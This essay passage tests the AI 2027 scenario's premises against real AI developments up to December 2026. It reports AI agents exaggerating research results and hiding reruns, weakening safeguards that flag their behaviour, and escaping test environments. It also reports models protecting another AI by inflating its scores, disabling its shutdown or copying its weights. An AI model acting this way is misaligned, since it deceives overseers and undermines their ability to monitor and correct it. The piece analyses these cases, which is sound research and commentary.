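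Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs destroy the datacentres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable by taking the choice away from governments. It would also create an armed enforcer that no government could overrule in time, which is much of what makes Consensus-1 powerful. The enforcer's job would be narrower than Consensus-1's, but a plan for keeping many centres of control would then depend on a system above all of them.

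He prefers to stop building chips at first and let the software improve slowly. If the deal then broke down, the race would be slower, because new datacentres take time to build. It would also be easier to add chips later than to persuade countries to destroy them. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. He mainly objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new kinds of AI are more likely than extra chips to break the methods that keep AIs safe. Spare computing power would also let companies use safer designs that run less efficiently.

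### Other ways the deal could fail

According to Friedman, the authors estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Alexander points to the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. A new president, a war over Taiwan or a dispute over who could destroy whose datacentres could end this agreement too.

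The authors worry less about secret projects. They calculate that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous takeoff, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project would win at below 10% in its scenario. Kokotajlo adds that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant datacentres could probably do it in months, which would make the case for a deal even stronger. A reader objects that even if China's secret project failed, China might gain because the deal slows America down. That would give China a reason to sign, but it wouldn't by itself put China in control.

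Kokotajlo's greatest fear is that regulators will misjudge something dangerous and approve it. Monitoring would not prevent this, because everyone could see what was happening and still disagree about whether it was a mistake. He cites a roughly 15% chance that Plan A would end in total catastrophe even if governments adopted it.

Friedman argues more broadly that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The authors do label Plan A a recommendation, and Kokotajlo argues that nobody can predict what will be politically possible after a few more years of AI. He has also changed his mind about the order and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, which would require less trust at the start.

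A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the American government doesn't take over the companies. The government does force a merger in both AI 2027's slowdown ending and the scenario with Elaris and NeuroMorph. If a president forced a merger under Plan A, there would again be only one American project, even if the treaty with China survived.

### Who is in control in 2040?

Under Plan A, control stays divided until about 2040. Dozens of companies run AIs of similar ability, governments command the armies, and America and China can each destroy most of the other's computing capacity. Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036, so ordinary people have less economic power than they do now. Their political influence depends on a dividend from the AI economy, open training records and honest AI advisers. Kokotajlo says power would be less concentrated than under the other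 plans for building superintelligence, but doesn't promise that it would be less concentrated than today.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that once people are very certain the AIs are aligned, they choose to hand over the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday decisions, but the AIs have the final say over things like nuclear weapons. If a leader attempted a coup or ordered a launch for no reason, the AIs would refuse.

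Each country might give its AIs its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would settle conflicts by bargaining. If all the AIs enforced one agreement that no government could cancel, the world would have a single centre of control, a singleton in Bostrom's sense, much as it does under Consensus-1. There would still be several centres of control if each country's AIs guarded only that country's weapons.

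That final order would come about very differently, though. The AIs behind Consensus-1 agree on its real terms in secret, and at least one of them is misaligned. Plan A's AIs would take over after a decade of public research, with many governments watching and free to extend the pause if they weren't convinced. People could even argue beforehand about how to divide space, since the authors have published a proposal that includes auctions for galaxies.

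## Checking the premises against the real AI race

AI 2027 gives dates for its events, so some of its premises should already hold. By December 2026 in the story, OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals, China has begun to nationalise its AI research, and AI is noticeably speeding up AI development. The American merger and the deal between the AIs come a year or more later, so their absence today is weak evidence against the scenario.

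### Three companies have taken turns in first place

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. When it released version 4.0 at the start of 2026, models from three companies scored within two points of each other. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.

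Anthropic led by the middle of the year, and its main competition was mostly its own models. Claude Opus 4.8 held first place for about a week before Claude Fable 5 replaced it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. Later in the summer, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, while only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as a small gain over Carbon. Despite that gain, Neon ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

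Three companies have held first place in the real AI race within a year, which contradicts AI 2027's premise of one dominant American company. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's domestic rivals are three to nine months behind it. The real race looks more like the AI Futures Project's later scenario, in which two American companies trail OpenBrain by a month.

The index covers only models the testers can use, though. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that AI companies have stronger models they haven't released. In AI 2027, OpenBrain also keeps Agent-4 to itself, so an outsider who looked only at public rankings would underestimate its lead. A real company could be hiding a lead of several months. That seems less likely while the companies keep overtaking each other, but a company that cared more about research than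 sales might not release its best model.

A high rank also doesn't mean a model can run a company's research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top Epoch's index.

### China is about as close as predicted, but not united

In AI 2027, China has 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. Kokotajlo and his colleagues checked both numbers in the summer of 2026. They found a gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a four-month gap is about five points.

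They suspected the real gap was longer. If it were four months, China should already have had a model as good as Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model from earlier in the year, and they doubted that it did. They still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's computing share, but said they didn't have a good sense of the true figure. They had even less data on the largest Chinese company and didn't grade that forecast. The lag therefore supports the scenario fairly well, but the computing share is mostly an educated guess.

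The scenario was less accurate about how China organises its research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues found no sign that the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects or given them overwhelming priority for chips. They aren't China experts, but they thought they would probably have heard if it had. Without that merger, no Chinese company is likely to have the 10% of the world's computing power that DeepCent has in the scenario.

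American officials also describe several Chinese contenders. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

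Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. In a November 2026 Reuters report, an unnamed US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it contributed, because a developer that trained its model on a rival's answers may also have good ideas of its own.

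In AI 2027, DeepCent steals Agent-2's weights and gets the whole model, including abilities that OpenBrain hasn't sold to anyone. Distillation needs access to a model's answers, so it works best on models that are for sale. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, as OpenBrain does, Chinese companies that relied on distillation would probably fall further behind, which would give them a stronger reason to steal weights. Kokotajlo and his colleagues doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached even the level of security their scenario gave OpenBrain by this point, though they say the weights themselves may be better protected.

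### How the forecast has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. They calculated a pace of progress for each prediction, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast as predicted. They put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July 2026 raised it to about 75% as more data came in.

The average hides large differences:

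| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was also behind schedule, but mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the speed-up was lower in early 2025 than they had assumed. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, and most of the predicted events happened when expected, including the arrival of computer-using agents that few people used.

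The result depends partly on how they average. They group related predictions before averaging, which gives 58–66%. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that method worse. They are grading their own work, but the predictions were specific and anyone can check the arithmetic in their published spreadsheet.

If everything happened at 65% of the story's speed, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing and staff to slow down, which would move the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. When they wrote this in February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after that, and Lifland about two.

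By the summer their forecasts had moved slightly earlier. In one of his methods, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) was doubling every five months. He counted coding as fully automated when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and guessed that this would happen once the multiple reached 20. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives spring 2028, about a year later than in the story. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest after a correction, the date would be autumn 2027.

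AI 2027 predicted fairly ordinary progress for 2025, so the accuracy of those predictions doesn't mean that the takeoff will be fast. Its unusual claim is that progress becomes many times faster once AIs do the research, and that stage hasn't begun.

### How much AI research AI does

OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks completed without human help:

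| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

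OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to hand over only suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same model. The figures also exclude tasks that researchers never thought of delegating, which probably include much of the hardest work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that interviewed researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

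Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

Neither company's figures show how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic trying to find out. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration, but METR thought AI assistance might explain about 80% of it.

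Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic may have trained its models too closely to them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so readers can't check it.

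Mowshowitz reads the result as several months ahead of AI 2027, which seems to clash with the authors' 75%. The difference comes partly from METR publishing four months after the authors revised their figure. Also, most of the authors' predictions concern how good AI is, while METR's figure concerns how fast it is improving.

METR's figure can be roughly converted to the scenario's progress multiplier, which covers only algorithmic research, or about half of all progress. If AI assistance causes 80% of the extra 0.9, it speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. All of that gain has to come from the algorithmic half, so algorithmic research must be running at about 2.4 times its normal speed. In AI 2027, the last version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 triples it in January 2027. On this measure, Anthropic was close to the story's schedule in October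 2026, or slightly ahead of it. But if we start from 1.4 instead of 1.9, the multiplier is only about 1.6, which is close to the scenario's figure for early 2026.

A small pilot experiment by METR points in the same direction. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave researchers eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. METR assigned the models at random, so the newer model probably caused the difference. But the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured goal, and it didn't test how much faster researchers work with AI than without it.

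### Can models invent a training method?

The takeoff in AI 2027 requires AIs that have their own research ideas, an ability Epoch AI tested directly in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved, in a paper neither model had seen. The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. They told each model to invent a new technique that beat a strong existing one, and gave it 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

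OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after adjustment for this and for gains outside the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't help.

Both models then exaggerated their results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. A company that automated its research with these models would have to check every result, which would use up much of the time it had saved.

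Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledging it. This suggests that carrying out an idea, and not only having one, is still difficult for AI. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies.

Epoch's test covers a single invention, and most human researchers would also fail to reproduce a particular good paper from scratch. Owen and Bye report that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. So AI has begun to speed up AI research but can't yet do it alone, which is roughly what AI 2027 describes for 2026. We can't tell from this evidence whether the multiplier will rise from about 2 to 50 within the following year.

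### Voluntary promises instead of a merger

The real American government has so far relied on promises from AI companies rather than forcing a merger, as it does in the slowdown ending. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The accord's name overstates its contents, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

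Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures don't transfer chips between companies or give government officials seats on the companies' governing bodies. If they work, the industry will have as many separate developers as before, each with somewhat better controls.

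The accord doesn't contradict the premise, because the merger in the story doesn't happen until November 2027. It creates a habit of dealing with the companies separately, but it could also help a later merger, because auditors and reporting lines would give officials a much better idea of what each company has.

Other parts of government are more active than in AI 2027, where Congress and the courts play almost no part before the leak. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, according to EconoTimes. The state wants a court to order safeguards. The lawsuit may take years, and a takeoff could be over by then, but it suggests that the executive branch is not the only actor that can restrain a company.

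### A treaty between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments talk about AI. The July meeting that Reuters describes included an argument about distillation, which concerns what Chinese companies may copy and is far from a treaty on computing. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web. The declaration also has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

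The lack of a treaty today is consistent with both endings, since neither has one before 2028.

METR's visit to Anthropic gives some idea of how hard verification would be. The company invited the inspectors and gave them what METR called unprecedented access, yet it could decline their requests and remove almost anything from the published report. An inspector from a rival state would need to see at least as much, and the host would have far stronger reasons to hide it. For now, neither government could confirm without spying what the other's best AI can do.

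### Readable thoughts and small deceptions

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain recovers by building models whose reasoning people can read. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A real company could still choose readable models. But that choice would put it at a greater disadvantage as hidden reasoning improves, and a company with two rivals a few weeks behind would be hurt more than OpenBrain was.

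Real AIs already misbehave in ways that resemble the early chapters of AI 2027. One example is the exaggerated write-ups in Epoch's test. Another is OpenAI's disclosure in October, reported by EconoTimes, that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. This looks more like Agent-3's behaviour than Agent-4's plot, because an agent that removes a safeguard to get a task done has no larger plan. But it does show that training can produce an AI that works against its own monitoring, which is one requirement of such a plot.

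No assessment comparable to METR's exists for a Chinese company, so there is no good evidence for the slowdown ending's assumption that alignment fails in China and succeeds in America.

### Experiments on models that deal with other models

Researchers have started to test whether AIs treat other AIs differently from how they treat people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. The difference was largest for products, where GPT-4 chose that item nearly nine times in ten and the human judges chose it little more than a third of the time.

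This could matter if AIs one day decide what to buy or whom to hire. It is poor evidence of solidarity, because nobody told the models who had written what. They may just favor the style they write in.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Potter, Crispino and colleagues, describes behavior closer to the pact in the race ending. They gave seven models ordinary office tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. Nobody asked the models to protect it, but some did, by inflating its test scores, changing the shutdown settings or copying its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown about 15% of the time when it had a record of bad relations with the other AI, and almost always when the record was good.

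If this behaviour carries over to real use, it is a problem for every plan in which one AI monitors another. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to watch Agent-4, and Safer-2 to check Safer-3. A monitor that covers for the AI it watches would make both arrangements useless, even without a secret agreement. But Potter and colleagues invented the offices and the AI coworkers in their tests, and the models may have been playing out a familiar kind of story. The protected AI also offered nothing in return, whereas Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 cooperate because each expects to gain by it, and either might well drop the other if that changed.

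Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested actual bargaining over small sums. Claude models bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees and made 186 deals with each other. In some versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave part of the group a weaker model. People with the stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker one generally didn't notice.

The second result has a worrying parallel in AI 2027, where DeepCent-2 has to approve a successor that the more capable Agent-5 helped to design. A party that can't tell it got a bad price for a bicycle is unlikely to recognise a hidden flaw in a superintelligence. Still, both sides in the market were versions of Claude, and the AIs never had to solve the commitment problem, because the employees worked together and had every reason to hand over the goods afterwards.

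None of these experiments involved an AI that could inspect another AI's weights, build a joint successor or start a war. Bargaining between superintelligences remains untested because testing it would require two of them to exist.

| Premise | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One American company is well ahead | Contradicted | Three companies have held first place within a year |
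| China is a few months behind, with about a tenth of the computing | Supported | The lag is four months or somewhat more, though the computing share is a rough estimate |
| China has one national project | Contradicted | Several companies still compete |
| Takeoff is fast | Untested | AI speeds up research but can't yet do it alone |
| AIs can align their successors | Untested | No AI has built a successor by itself |
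| Hard power passes to AI-run industry and armies | Untested | The story dates this to 2028 and later |
| Leading AIs are misaligned | Supported for small deceptions, untested for plots to take control | Agents exaggerate results and have weakened safeguards |
| No human body stops a misaligned AI | Untested | Auditors and courts are involved earlier than in the story, but no AI has resisted them |
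| Developers can read their AIs' reasoning | Partly contradicted | Models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning |
| Alignment succeeds in America and fails in China | Untested | Nobody has made a comparable assessment in China |
| The United States merges its AI companies | Untested | The government relies on voluntary promises, a year before the story's merger |
| The United States and China sign a treaty | Untested | They have talked, but the story's treaty is at least 18 months away |
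| AIs of different developers cooperate against humans | Untested | Some models protect other AIs in staged settings, without a deal |
| Superintelligences can make a binding deal | Untested | No superintelligence exists |
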